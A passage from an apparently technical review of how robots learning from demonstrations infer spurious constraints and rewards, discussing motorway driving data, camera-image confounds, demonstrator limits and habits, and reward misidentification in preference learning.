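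The simulator may also contribute. In the simplified task, the program controls only acceleration. If the simulated car cannot steer, it cannot copy a driver who drifts within a lane or changes lanes. Its lateral position will then differ from the drivers' for a reason unrelated to caution.

A constraint that penalized driving in the left lane instead of driving fast could work well on these German motorways. On a British motorway, where the fast lane is on the right, it would penalize driving in the slow lane but not the fast one. It could also fail in Germany during a traffic jam, when the left lane may be no faster than the right.

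Lateral position is less clearly irrelevant to the recorded drivers. Gaurav chose the list of relevant inputs by hand, using knowledge of driving, and acknowledges in the thesis that the method is hard to judge when the true list is unknown. German law generally forbids overtaking on the right, so a driver's lane can be a cause of their behaviour: a driver in the right-hand lane may hold back to avoid passing a slower car on the left, while a driver in the left-hand lane has no such reason to hold back. A program that selected lateral position might have found a real rule, a stand-in for speed, or some of each, and the ranking would look the same in all three cases.

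### What recordings can settle

Large recordings can still separate some of these explanations, because a car's speed doesn't completely determine its lane. A researcher could compare drivers in different lanes who have the same speed, the same kind of vehicle in front and similar traffic around them. If they keep the same distance, the lane probably has no effect on following distance. With 110,000 vehicles, highD may contain enough such pairs. Gaurav and colleagues used roughly 100 trajectories from one scenario, which are much less likely to contain enough.

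In the films, the second lane from the right is the middle lane on roads with three lanes in each direction, but the fast lane on roads with two. A constraint that relies on position across the road should therefore do worse when a researcher trains it on one layout and tests it on the other, while one that relies on speed and distance should do about as well on both. The 5,600 lane changes also allow a comparison of the same driver in two lanes, but this comparison is confounded because drivers usually change lanes for a reason, such as a truck ahead, and the traffic around them changes along with the lane.

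These comparisons control only for what the drone can record. A driver may keep back because of a passenger, a worn tyre or a brake light three cars ahead. If such a reason is also related to the choice of lane, the lane will seem to affect following distance even after the researcher has matched speed and traffic.

The choice of recordings can also create a rule. Gaurav and colleagues ran a second study, on sideways movement during lane changes, using exiD, another set of German motorway recordings. They selected about 1,000 trajectories in which a driver changed lanes with no other vehicles around. Their method learned a constraint against moving away from the target lane, and 10 m from that lane it also required a sideways speed of at least 1 m/s towards it. They consider this reasonable, and it does describe the recordings, but the researchers had selected only completed lane changes,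 so the sample excluded drivers who started one and then abandoned it. The rule also can't be about avoiding a collision, since no other vehicles were nearby. A car that treated it as a safety constraint might fail to abandon a lane change when another car appeared.

The strictness of a learned rule can also depend on a setting that the designer must choose because the data do not supply it. In the thesis, Gaurav trained a version of the method on highD in which this setting is the share of demonstrations that must satisfy the constraint. The forbidden region did not overlap with the drivers' behaviour when the share was 90 per cent, but covered some of it at 50 per cent. Without a true rule to compare against, nobody can say which result is correct.

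An intervention would avoid most of these problems, and the benchmark's trained demonstrators make one possible. A researcher could start the same car one lane further left, at the same speed and the same distances from surrounding vehicles, and check whether the learned cost changes when the demonstrator's driving does not. For human drivers, the researcher could use a driving simulator to put the same person behind the same truck in either lane.

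## Background colour, clutter and lighting in camera images

The constraint learner in the highway study received two numbers per step, and the one for Gaurav's Ant robot received 121. A colour image of 200 by 200 pixels contains 120,000. These numbers capture the colour, shadow and position of everything in view, but nothing in the image labels wet ground or a cup. The learner has to build its own features from the pixels, so a designer can't exclude shade by leaving it off the list of inputs.

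The studies of background colour and clutter in this section concern copied policies, and the studies of lighting mostly concern learned costs. None infers a constraint. A constraint learner trained on the same images would be exposed to the same correlations but could make quite different mistakes.

### Why one set of images fits many rules

Dai and colleagues use linear regression to explain the robot that learns to reach beside a bowl instead of for a cup. In their model, the robot multiplies its inputs by a set of weights W to get its action. Suppose it measures each object's position from that object's average place in the demonstrations. If the cup always stands beside the bowl, the two numbers are equal in every frame. The robot can then reach the cup by giving the cup's position a weight of 1, the bowl's position a weight of 1, or each a weight of a half. In general, if W* is the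 correct set of weights, W* + V gives the same actions for any V that satisfies

inputs × V = 0

Here V could add a half to the bowl's weight and subtract a half from the cup's. Regression software that minimises the size of the weights would give each object a weight of one half. If someone then moves the bowl 30 cm further from the cup, the robot's hand misses the cup by 15 cm.

Not every correlation between inputs has this effect, although Dai and colleagues write as if it did. If the teacher moves the bowl in even one error-free demonstration, only a weight of 1 on the cup fits all the data. But with images, exact relationships between inputs are almost unavoidable. A linear policy with 120,000 inputs has unique weights only if there are at least 120,000 independent frames, so twenty demonstrations would have to last at least 6,000 frames each.

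A linear constraint has the same freedom, as with the penalties for water and shadow in the courtyard.

### Two ways to pull out a book

A policy can also go wrong when the demonstrations include exceptions. The bookshelf experiment in *CUPID* (2025), which Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, also reports, tested this on a real robot arm. The arm had to pull a target book from a shelf. If the book stood alone, a horizontal pull was enough. If another book lay on top, the arm had to pull vertically so that the top book didn't fall. The 120 demonstrations were divided like this:

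| | White background | Dark background |
|---|---|---|
| Book alone, horizontal pull | 60 | 0 |
| Another book on top, vertical pull | 20 | 40 |

The stacked book predicts the motion in all 120 demonstrations, and the background predicts it in only 100. Even so, a policy trained on a random sample of these demonstrations succeeded in just 44 per cent of 25 test runs. It often pulled horizontally with a book on top, and the top book fell. *CUPID* reasonably attributes this to the white background, but every test used a white background. A robot that had trouble seeing the stacked book, or that tended to pull horizontally everywhere, would have failed the same tests. Repeating them with a dark card behind the shelf would have shown whether the background was the cause.

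The remedy was to find the demonstrations that had done the most harm. The program runs the trained policy 25 times and gives each run a score R of +1 for success or −1 for failure. For every action in a run, it estimates how much more likely that action would have become if a particular demonstration had counted slightly more in training. This estimate, called an influence function, comes from the network's gradients and requires no retraining. The program then combines the estimates into one score for each demonstration:

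score = average over runs of (R / H) × (sum of the demonstration's influences on the run's actions)

Suppose that one horizontal demonstration has an average influence of 2 per step on every horizontal pull and none on vertical ones. If the policy pulls horizontally in 20 of the 25 runs, succeeding in 6 and failing in 14, the demonstration scores 2 × (6 − 14) / 25 = −0.64. The demonstration itself is sound, but the data contain too many like it.

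In the experiment, the method identified horizontal pulls against a white background as the harmful demonstrations. Removing such demonstrations left a more balanced set, and a policy trained on it succeeded in 21 of 25 runs (84 per cent), compared with 11 before. Chance would rarely produce such a difference.

A rival method, Demo-SCORE, trains a classifier to distinguish the states in successful runs from those in failed ones, then keeps the demonstrations that most resemble successful runs. The classifier appears to have associated failure with the stacked book, which tended to be in view in failed runs. It could not associate failure with the white background, which was present in every run. Discarding demonstrations with stacked books would worsen the original correlation, because those demonstrations show the vertical pull.

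Constraint learners also compare two sets of states, but they would not necessarily make the same mistake with these images. Suppose a learner's reward favours the horizontal pull by 0.6 units, and the learner can penalize horizontal pulls when a book lies on top or when the background is dark. The nominal policy pulls horizontally in all 120 scenes. With a learning rate of 1, the first round sets the penalty for a stacked book at 60/120 = 0.5 and the penalty for a dark background at 40/120 = 0.33. The policy now pulls vertically where both penalties apply, but it still pulls horizontally in the 20 scenes with a stacked book and a white background, so the next round raises the penalty for a stacked book by 20/120, to 0.67. The policy then matches the demonstrators and learning stops.

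Unlike the copied policy, this robot would handle stacked books correctly against any background. But the penalty for a dark background is still 0.33, because no demonstration shows a lone book against one. With a budget of zero, the robot could never pull a book horizontally from a dark shelf.

### Marking the objects that matter

Removing demonstrations helps only if the rest contain enough exceptions. Dai and colleagues instead ask teachers to indicate what guided them. Before a demonstration, the teacher sticks small printed markers on the relevant objects and can also name objects aloud. A program finds these objects in the images and blacks out everything else. One network learns to act from the blacked-out images, and some of its features must also reproduce the markers' positions. Another network then learns to extract the same features from the full images, so the robot needs no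 markers after training.

The researchers tested this on a real robot arm with four tabletop tasks. Each had a misleading correlation in training that disappeared in the tests. In one task, a yellow cup always stood behind the button the robot had to press during training. With 10 or 20 demonstrations per task, the method outperformed two others on all four tasks. One of the other methods received images with the relevant objects already picked out, yet it succeeded in less than 15 per cent of tests. Dai and colleagues suggest that it failed because it also used the whole image, including the clutter, and because it lost track of objects when the gripper touched them.

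Ten people also had five minutes each to teach the arm to put a cup under a coffee machine. They gave about eleven demonstrations without markers and spoken prompts, or nine with them. Policies trained on the pooled data succeeded in more than 77 per cent of tests with the extra information and about 40 per cent without it.

The policy trained without markers failed to pick up the cup in 48 per cent of tests, compared with 15 per cent for the policy trained with them, even though the cup always started in the same place. Clutter may have interfered with the first policy, as Dai and colleagues suggest, but causal confusion probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Markers also supply precise positions, which would help a robot grip a cup even without causal confusion.

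Markers depend on the teacher's judgement, and Dai and colleagues warn that people may forget an essential object or mark an irrelevant one. In constraint learning, forgetting the hazard could be dangerous. If nobody marks the courtyard's puddle, the program blacks it out, and the learner has to explain the detour by something else, like the robot that cannot sense water. Marking the puddle doesn't solve the problem either, because the program keeps everything inside a box around the marked object, including the shadow. Markers can separate objects, such as a cup and a bowl, but they can't separate the wetness of a patch of ground from its darkness.

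### Following the demonstrator's gaze

Gaze requires less effort from the demonstrator than markers do. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded people's eye movements while they played Atari games or drove in the CARLA simulator. For each frame, a program makes a mask that is brightest where the person was looking, with fainter spots for where they looked just before and after. Training then minimizes

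L = L_BC + λ × L_gaze

L_BC is the usual error in predicting the demonstrator's actions. L_gaze is the mean squared difference between the gaze mask and a map of the image regions that most strongly activate the network. λ sets the weight of L_gaze. The trained policy does not need an eye tracker.

The Atari data covered 15 games and 1,160 minutes of play. On the ordinary games, gaze raised scores by an average of 13.0 per cent over plain behavioural cloning. In the test of de Haan and colleagues, where the screen displays the previous action, the average gain was 27.1 per cent. The driving data consisted of 200 demonstrations, 20 for each of ten tasks. Gaze improved the driving score by 8.2 per cent on routes from the training data and by 8.5 per cent on routes with new combinations of weather and light. The much larger figures in the paper's abstract, 179 and 76 per cent, compare the method's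 gain over cloning with the gains of other methods.

The Atari scores also show that some confusion remained after training with gaze. Displaying the previous action lowered plain cloning's score in all 15 games. In 11 of them, the policy trained with gaze scored lower with the display than plain cloning did without it.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that a policy will ignore incidental features if those features don't affect where the expert looks and if the network's features can be recovered from the gaze mask alone. They acknowledge that neither condition holds in practice. Experts get distracted, and a network that kept only the information in the gaze mask would often lack what it needs to choose an action. The method also isn't designed for the copycat problem, since the movement of the car or ball the expert is watching can reveal the last action.

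Gaze data can also mislead a network about what people avoid. Someone who crosses the courtyard every day may walk round the puddle without looking at it, and training on that person's gaze would discourage the network from using the water as a cue at all. Someone who does look at the puddle is also looking at the shadow, so gaze, like a marker, indicates a place but not which of its properties matters.

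### Shadow and terrain colour

No published study appears to show a program learning from human-driven routes and mistaking shadow or terrain colour for an obstacle. The closest work concerns learned costs for navigation, which are learned rewards with the sign reversed. *CRESTE* (Zhang, Sikchi and colleagues, 2025) trained a small wheeled robot on three hours of expert demonstrations from parks, streets and campuses. The robot converts its sensor readings into a map of the cost of crossing each patch of ground.

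In an unfamiliar area, the system needed 0.76 human interventions per 100 metres with a camera and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. With a single camera it needed 1.38, although the results varied widely over five trials. The researchers attribute lidar's advantage to its robustness against severe lighting effects such as lens flare, which degrade the cost maps. This is evidence that lighting can distort a learned cost, but it does so by degrading the image, not through a correlation in the demonstrations.

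The same study tested a way to correct a cost that relies on the wrong features. Where the robot's planned route differs from the expert's, a program generates alternative routes and a person marks the unacceptable ones. Adding these rejected routes to the training data cut interventions by about 70 per cent in both familiar and unfamiliar places. In the courtyard, a person could reject a route through a sunlit puddle, which would raise the cost of water. Accepting a route through dry shade would not change the cost of shade, because the method doesn't train on accepted routes.

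The classifier in *Fast Incremental Learning for Off-Road Robot Navigation* (2016) was sensitive to shadows and lighting. However, the robot learned to drive on carpet and avoid a stone floor from an image in which a person had labelled the two surfaces, not from demonstrations. *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation* (2023) does learn off-road costs from demonstrations, but it uses lidar data. Lidar provides its own light, so a shadow on the ground would not appear as a dark patch.

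*Incorporating Human Domain Knowledge into Large Scale Cost Function Learning* (2016) reports a spurious penalty in learned driving costs, though one unrelated to lighting. All the learned cost maps showed extra obstacles from about 13 metres ahead of the vehicle, which was the length of the demonstrated paths. During training, the planner's routes crossed the ground beyond that distance and the demonstrations never did, so the learner tended to treat distant ground as impassable. A shadow that drivers happened never to cross could acquire a cost in the same way, but the lighting example remains hypothetical until someone records such a case.

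## Avoidance that reflects the demonstrator's own limits or habits

Spurious constraints can also come from the demonstrator rather than from properties of the scene such as shade, lane position and background colour. Demonstrators may avoid something because they are unable to stop in time, dislike a route or are used to another one. A constraint learner that treats all avoidance as obedience to a general rule will infer that everyone is prohibited from doing what these demonstrators avoided.

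### Too close to stop

Suppose a heavily loaded delivery cart supplies the demonstrations. It travels at 2 m/s and can slow by at most 0.5 m/s each second, so it needs 2² / (2 × 0.5) = 4 m to stop. Its only rule is not to hit the courtyard wall. If we ignore steering, a cart that obeys this rule is never 3 m from the wall and heading toward it at full speed, because it couldn't stop in time. That state never appears in the demonstrations, so the learner may forbid it along with the collision.

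Control engineers distinguish the failure set, the states in which a collision has already happened, from the backward reachable tube, which also includes every state from which a collision is inevitable. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that, under ideal conditions, constraint learning recovers the tube.

They first show that safe demonstrations can't distinguish the two sets. A demonstrator who must avoid the failure set also has to stay out of the tube, because every path from there ends in failure, and one who must avoid the tube also avoids the failure set, because the tube contains it. The optimal behaviour is therefore the same under both rules.

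The proof then works out which set the learner will mark. The learner's first policy has no constraint and includes some randomness, so it visits every state with some probability. The best classifier between the policy's states and the demonstrator's gives each state s the cost

c(s) = log(ρ_policy(s) / ρ_demonstrator(s))

where ρ measures how often each of them visits the state. Inside the tube the demonstrator's frequency is zero, so the cost is infinite. Outside it the cost is finite, because the proof assumes that the demonstrator also behaves with some randomness and occasionally visits every safe state.

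Real demonstrators leave many safe states unvisited, so the assumption is more realistic when the demonstrations cover several tasks. Even then, the result concerns only which states are forbidden and doesn't address which of their properties made them dangerous.

Qadri and colleagues tested the result on two simulated cars driving around a circular obstacle. The agile car could vary its speed and turning rate by up to 1.5 units, and the clumsy one by up to 0.7. A disturbance could push either car off course. They computed each car's true tube on a grid of eight million cells and ran Kim and colleagues' multi-task method on about 200 demonstrations per car, each with a different start and goal. The learned regions resembled the computed tubes, and the clumsy car's region was larger than the agile car's. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to parts of the space that the demonstrations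 hardly covered.

The agile car's tube was almost the same as the obstacle. Earlier studies mostly used agile robots, which may be why researchers assumed the learner was finding the failure set.

### Moving the constraint to another body

A constraint that depends on one robot's brakes may not suit another robot. Qadri and colleagues analysed this case mathematically, without an experiment. Suppose a light cart can brake at 4 m/s², so it stops from 2 m/s within 0.5 m. If it follows a constraint learned from a heavy cart that brakes more slowly, it stays safe but wastes time at every wall by slowing down long before it needs to.

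Transfer in the other direction does less harm. A constraint learned from a robot that can stop instantly is just the failure set, and the heavy cart can use it without becoming too cautious. However, the cart has to plan far enough ahead, because a controller that checks only whether the next state is forbidden would brake too late to avoid the wall.

Qadri and colleagues' premises also imply that a constraint learned from a moderately agile robot does not make a clumsier one too cautious, although they conclude that it does. Suppose a medium cart needs 2 m to stop, so its constraint forbids driving toward the wall at full speed from less than 2 m away. A heavy cart, which needs more distance to stop, would also hit the wall from there, so it had to avoid that position anyway. A constraint learned from another robot is too strict only in situations that the new robot could escape but the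 demonstrator could not.

The learned constraint isn't spurious for the heavy cart itself, because distance and speed do determine when it brakes. At 1 m/s the cart needs only 1 m to stop, so it can safely come closer than it can at higher speeds. The constraint leaves out braking power, which is the same in every demonstration and so never appears relevant. An intervention that fits better brakes and leaves the scene unchanged could expose the omission. If the cart then brakes later, the old rule depended partly on the old brakes. The constraint is specific to one body, and on a body with better brakes it causes the same needless avoidance as a spurious constraint.

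Qadri and colleagues suggest learning one constraint from each of several robots and forbidding only the states that every constraint forbids, though they have not yet tested this. With the three carts, it would leave a margin of 0.5 m at full speed. The method would drop constraints that reflect only some robots' physical limits, but it would keep a rule against shade if every cart had avoided shade. It would also permit a real hazard if any one of the learned constraints left it out.

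### A safe route that people dislike

Suppose the pedestrians can also leave the courtyard by a covered arcade or an open path. The learner's reward is 10 for the arcade and 9 for the path. Both are safe, but the pedestrians dislike the noise in the arcade, which lowers its value to them from 10 to 5, so they nearly always take the path.

In Scobee and Sastry's model, the probability of a route grows exponentially with its reward, so the learner predicts that 73 per cent of pedestrians will use the arcade. Only 1.8 per cent do, so there is an 83 per cent chance that none of ten pedestrians will. If none does, the learner calculates that the probability of ten walks along the path is 0.27¹⁰, or about two in a million, with the arcade allowed, and one with it forbidden. The observed walks are therefore about 500,000 times more likely under a prohibition, although none exists.

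If the learner could also consider a dislike of 5 units, that explanation would give the ten walks a probability of 0.83, and the odds in favour of the prohibition over the dislike would be only 1.2 to one. As with the robot that cannot sense water, the learner is confident in the prohibition because the true explanation is not among those it considers.

An incorrect reward can also cause the learner to miss a hazard. If the learner undervalues a wet short cut, it will expect people to take the dry route anyway and have little reason to infer a constraint. In the motorway recordings, the learner may have made the opposite error by mistaking some drivers' preference for staying well back for a constraint.

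A demonstrator who dislikes something can behave identically to one who is following a rule against it. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) proves this for demonstrators whose objective includes a suitable bonus for randomness. For them, the best policy under a limit on cost c is also the best unconstrained policy for the reward r − ξc, where r is the original reward and ξ is a penalty per unit of cost. But the right penalty depends on the task, so this reward may give the wrong behaviour when the dynamics or the constraints change.

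Comparing several tasks can therefore help distinguish a constraint from a preference. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* that a single fixed penalty may be unable to explain two demonstrators who obey the same constraint but pursue different rewards, even if the learner knows both rewards. In the courtyard, a researcher could vary the value of the open path. If building work reduced it to 3, about 88 per cent of the pedestrians who merely disliked noise would use the arcade, while those obeying a rule would still take the path.

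### When a better route counts as a violation

Zhang and colleagues' method generates its own examples of forbidden behaviour, and it relies on the assumption about the reward when it labels them. The program takes a 24-step stretch of a demonstration, randomly alters the actions in 64 ways and predicts the results with a learned model of the robot. For each altered stretch, it adds the reward earned to an estimate of what the robot could earn afterwards. If the total is higher than the demonstrator's, the program treats the altered stretch as a violation.

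A demonstrator whose total was as high as the constraint allowed would already have chosen any better stretch that broke no rule. This argument works only if the learner and the demonstrator value everything alike. Switching from the path to the arcade raises the learner's total from 9 to 10 but lowers the pedestrian's from 9 to 5. If one of the random alterations led through the arcade, the program would forbid the arcade, even though no rule prohibited it and the pedestrian had chosen well.

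The method also relies on the reward when it examines the demonstrations themselves. It uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which the best solution to a constrained problem must satisfy. Roughly, if a small change to the demonstrator's path would raise the reward, either the robot's dynamics or the constraint must prevent it. Suppose a pedestrian walks 3 m from a noisy fan when the shortest line passes 1 m from it. If the learner's reward leaves out the noise, the method can account for the detour by placing the edge of a forbidden region 3 m from the fan.

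Zhang and colleagues checked the generated violations on five simulated robot tasks. Between 92 and 100 per cent of the selected stretches broke the constraint somewhere, although on one task a quarter of the states in those stretches were harmless. These are good results, but the experts in the test pursued the same reward that the learner used.

The researchers also tried replacing the true reward with a neural network's estimate of it. One network learned only the reward's value, while another also learned its gradient, or how the reward changes with small changes in state and action. The table gives the average number of steps out of 1,000 that broke the true constraint.

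| Task | True reward | Estimate of value | Estimate of value and gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, limit on running speed | 2.8 | 7.1 | 2.3 |
| Ant, limit on joint speed | 15.3 | 89.4 | 67.0 |
| Hopper | 17.6 | 65.1 | 37.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 54.3 | 133.5 | 51.1 |
| Walker | 74.3 | 138.0 | 100.2 |

Learning the gradient reduced violations on average on every task, though results varied widely between runs. But both networks could learn from the true reward, so the test measures the effect of an imprecise reward, whereas the pedestrians' dislike of noise would be missing from the reward. A more direct test would train experts with a private dislike, withhold it from the learner, and count how many of the selected stretches were safe.

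### Safety without a known reward

Lindner and colleagues' own method, CoCoRL, doesn't use the demonstrators' rewards. It describes each demonstrator by the average total of every feature they encounter, such as steps on wet ground and steps in shade, and assumes that each unknown cost is a weighted sum of these features. If two demonstrators both keep a cost within its limit, any mixture of their behaviour does too, because its cost lies between theirs. CoCoRL therefore permits every policy whose feature totals lie in the convex hull of the demonstrators' totals, the smallest convex region that contains them all.

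In the courtyard, every pedestrian takes zero steps on wet ground or in shade, so the hull is a single point and the robot must avoid both. If another pedestrian takes four steps through dry shade, the hull expands to include zero to four steps in shade. The robot must still avoid wet ground, even in sunlight.

Lindner and colleagues prove that every policy CoCoRL permits is safe, even if the demonstrators chose poor routes. The guarantee doesn't depend on why people avoided the arcade, because CoCoRL keeps the arcade off limits until a demonstrator uses it. It therefore also keeps any spurious constraint that the demonstrations don't contradict. Without further assumptions, no method could permit more and still guarantee safety, because any policy outside the hull is unsafe under some rewards and costs for which all the demonstrators behaved optimally.

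Because of this caution, the method needs many varied demonstrations. In a simulated four-way road junction, CoCoRL needed about 200 to earn high rewards. With fewer, the search sometimes found no permitted policy, so the car stood still before the junction and earned no reward. Designers must also choose the features, and the guarantee fails if they leave out the hazard.

Kim and colleagues object that CoCoRL only replays what the experts did and may do very badly on a new task. The experiments partly support this objection. In gridworlds whose dynamics stayed the same, CoCoRL did exactly as well as a program that picked the best demonstrated policy. But at the road junction, it learned from cars turning left and right and then drove straight on safely. It could do this because the hull limits only the totals of the features, so the exact movements can differ from those demonstrated. CoCoRL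 also stayed safe when the gridworld's dynamics changed, while the copied policies did not.

### Habits that differ between people

When demonstrations come from several groups of people, a learner can compare the groups' habits. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) does this for learned rewards, not for constraints.

Suppose 40 couriers and 10 office workers cross the courtyard to the same exit. Each courier takes four steps along the left-hand wall because the couriers' depot is on that side, and the office workers take none. A learner that pools all 50 walks finds an average of 3.2 steps along the wall per walk, with no record of who took them. It may therefore reward walking by the wall, which is only the larger group's habit. Ovinnikov and colleagues describe this as selection bias, because every step in the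 pooled data is labelled as expert behaviour, which makes the most common demonstrators' preferences seem to be part of the task.

Their remedy keeps the groups separate and looks for a reward that suits all of them. A neural network φ turns each trajectory into features, and weights ψ turn the features into a reward. If L_e measures how badly this reward predicts the behaviour of group e, the program minimizes

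Σ_e [ L_e + λ × ‖∇_ψ L_e‖² ]

with the gradient ∇_ψ taken at fixed weights of 1. The gradient is zero when changing the weights slightly would not improve the predictions for that group. The penalty therefore grows when different groups would prefer different weights, and λ sets its strength.

In the simplest version of the method, the penalty for each group is the squared difference between its average features and those the model predicts. If the model predicts 3.2 steps by the wall, the penalty is (4 − 3.2)² = 0.64 for the couriers and (0 − 3.2)² = 10.24 for the office workers. Both groups always reach the exit, so predicting this adds no penalty. The network can lower the total penalty by giving the wall less prominence.

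Ovinnikov and colleagues first tested the penalty in a gridworld where three groups took different paths to the same goal, and one group supplied most of the trajectories. Without the penalty, the learned reward followed the recorded paths too closely and partly failed to guide a policy to the goal. Adding the penalty produced a reward that reflected all three paths. In a second gridworld, where five groups travelled to the right, only the penalized reward increased steadily in that direction.

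They also tested the method on simulated robots. They learned a reward from ten demonstrations, changed the robot's body mass, and trained a new policy on the learned reward. The table gives the true reward these policies earned with one of the three underlying algorithms they tried.

| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
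| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

The smoothness penalty discourages abrupt changes in the reward and does not depend on who supplied each demonstration. On Hopper and HalfCheetah it did about as well as the invariance penalty, so much of the improvement there may have nothing to do with causes. The researchers also chose the penalty strengths separately for each robot, which makes the results look better than they should. The demonstrators' "habits" were random noise added to the actions of trained policies, and the test changed the robot's body without breaking a known misleading correlation. The gridworld experiments therefore resemble the courtyard example more closely than the robot experiments do.

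A designer could add the same penalty to a constraint learner. If only the couriers avoided the noisy arcade, a cost on the arcade would predict their behaviour well and the office workers' badly, so the penalty would make the learner less likely to infer that cost.

### A habit that everyone shares

The penalty doesn't help when all groups behave alike. If couriers and office workers both avoid the courtyard's wet, shaded corner, a cost on water and a cost on shade explain both groups' behavior equally well.

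Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, prove a general version of this limit for prediction. Their data come from several environments, which could be groups of demonstrators. Stable features have the same relation to the outcome in every environment, while the relation of misleading features may vary. In a linear model with normally distributed noise, if the misleading relation is also the same in every environment, no amount of data can identify the stable features.

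When the relation does vary, the amount of data needed depends on how much it varies. Under further conditions, the data required grows in proportion to 1/γ², where γ measures the differences between environments, so halving γ quadruples the data required. In the paper's experiments on artificial data, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of stable features that the program found from 20 to 100 per cent. In a separate comparison, using ten times as many samples raised the share from 70 to 100 per cent.

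The variation must also affect every misleading feature. One condition that usually ensures this requires at least d − k + 1 environments, where d is the number of features and k is the number of stable ones. With 20 features, four of them stable, that means 17 groups of demonstrators. Fewer can be enough if the misleading features vary in a simpler pattern.

Even when the data are enough to identify the right answer, a computer may not be able to find it in a reasonable time. Zhou and colleagues construct problems that an exhaustive search can solve with a manageable number of samples. They prove that any fast algorithm that solved these problems with a similar number of samples would also solve a second problem, which involves finding a few relevant features among many. An algorithm is "fast" if its running time grows only as a power of the problem's size. They assume that no fast algorithm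 can solve the second problem, but nobody has proved this.

The result describes the worst case. Comparing wetness with shade in the courtyard is trivial, but there are already 199 million ways to choose five of the 121 inputs of Gaurav's Ant robot. On Zhou and colleagues' artificial data, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many samples as an exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy.

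Fast methods can work well when the misleading correlations visibly change between environments and the real ones don't. A designer could measure how strongly each feature correlates with avoidance in each group of demonstrators. If these correlations hardly differ between groups, Zhou and colleagues' results suggest recruiting people with different habits before recording more walks by the same people.

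## A feeding robot and a laptop: the same error in learned rewards

Research on learned rewards produced both the method of comparing groups of demonstrators and the most complete tests of causal confusion. In these tests, researchers know the true reward, can break a chosen correlation, and can watch how a robot's behavior changes as a result. No published study of constraint learning appears to have had all three of these features.

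Rewards are relevant because, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved for some demonstrators, a penalty in the reward can produce the same behaviour as a limit on cost. Algorithms for constrained reinforcement learning often use such a penalty. They multiply the cost by a weight λ, subtract the result from the reward, and raise λ until the total cost is within the limit. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) proves that a constraint learner doesn't need a separate weight if it can scale the cost freely, since a cost of 1 with a weight of 3 has the same effect as a cost of 3 with a weight of 1. Under this condition, inferring a constraint c amounts to inferring a reward r − c, where r is the known reward.

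Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) find in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that learning a correction to the reward takes less data than learning a constraint, but that the correction may not keep the robot safe in a new environment. Studies of rewards are therefore better evidence about which feature a learner will pick than about how a robot will behave with what it has learned.

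### Feeding from behind the head

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, made the first systematic study of the error in learned rewards. Their learner used pairwise preferences instead of demonstrations. A judge compares two trajectories, A and B, and picks the better one. A network then learns a reward r that makes the judge's choices likely:

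P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This is Scobee and Sastry's exponential rule with only two trajectories to choose from.

The judge was a program that applied a known reward, so the researchers could check what the network had learned. They used three simulated tasks: a two-jointed arm touching a target (Reacher), a robot arm feeding a patient with a spoon, and a robot arm scratching an itch on a patient's arm. To get both good and bad examples, they replaced anywhere from none to all of a trained policy's actions with random ones. This gave them 324 trajectories per task, and comparing every pair produced 52,326 preferences. They tested each learned reward on 1,770 pairs from 60 other trajectories, then trained a new policy to maximize it.

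| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.966 | 0.100 | 0.827 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.603 | 0.990 |
| Itch scratching | 0.928 | 0.013 | 0.970 |

The error was in the learned rewards, not the policy training, because the failing policy scored higher than the successful one under each learned reward. In the feeding task, the failing policy scored 277 and the successful one scored 124.

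The true feeding reward depends on the absolute distance between spoon and mouth, but the learned reward used the signed distance along the line from the front of the head to the back. Suppose −30 cm means 30 cm in front of the mouth and +10 cm means 10 cm behind it. Nearly all the training movements approached from the front, where moving from −30 to −10 raises both rewards. At +10 the true reward is lower than at the mouth but the learned reward is higher, so the robot pushed the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

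Like the motorway learners' penalty on very large gaps, this is a borderline case of causal confusion, because the network used the right input in the wrong way. Selecting inputs statistically would not have helped, since any good method would keep the distance to the mouth. Moving the spoon behind the head while holding everything else fixed would have exposed the mistake at once.

More data helped with feeding but did not solve the problem. The success rate was 6 per cent with 780 preferences, 44 per cent with 7,140 and 60 per cent with all 52,326. On the other two tasks the rate never rose above 10 per cent. Results were better on a fourth task, making HalfCheetah run, where the learned reward was wrong with 780 preferences but roughly right with the larger sets. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, one of the network's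 inputs.

### Distractors, noise and hidden causes

The Reacher failure is a clearer case of confusion. The policy folded the arm and spun it as fast as it could. Joint speed plays no part in the true reward, but it was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, so the network gave it a small positive weight. Spinning produces speeds far outside the normal range, so even a small weight on speed can outweigh the rest of the learned reward. When Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant inputs, performance improved drastically, and each extra irrelevant input they left in made it worse.

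They also made the judge less reliable in four separate ways. It sometimes preferred the slightly worse trajectory, gave less weight to early steps, skipped pairs in which both trajectories were poor, or made a random mistake 10 per cent of the time. Policies became much worse, although accuracy on test pairs stayed high. The first kind of noise mislabelled fewer than 3 per cent of pairs.

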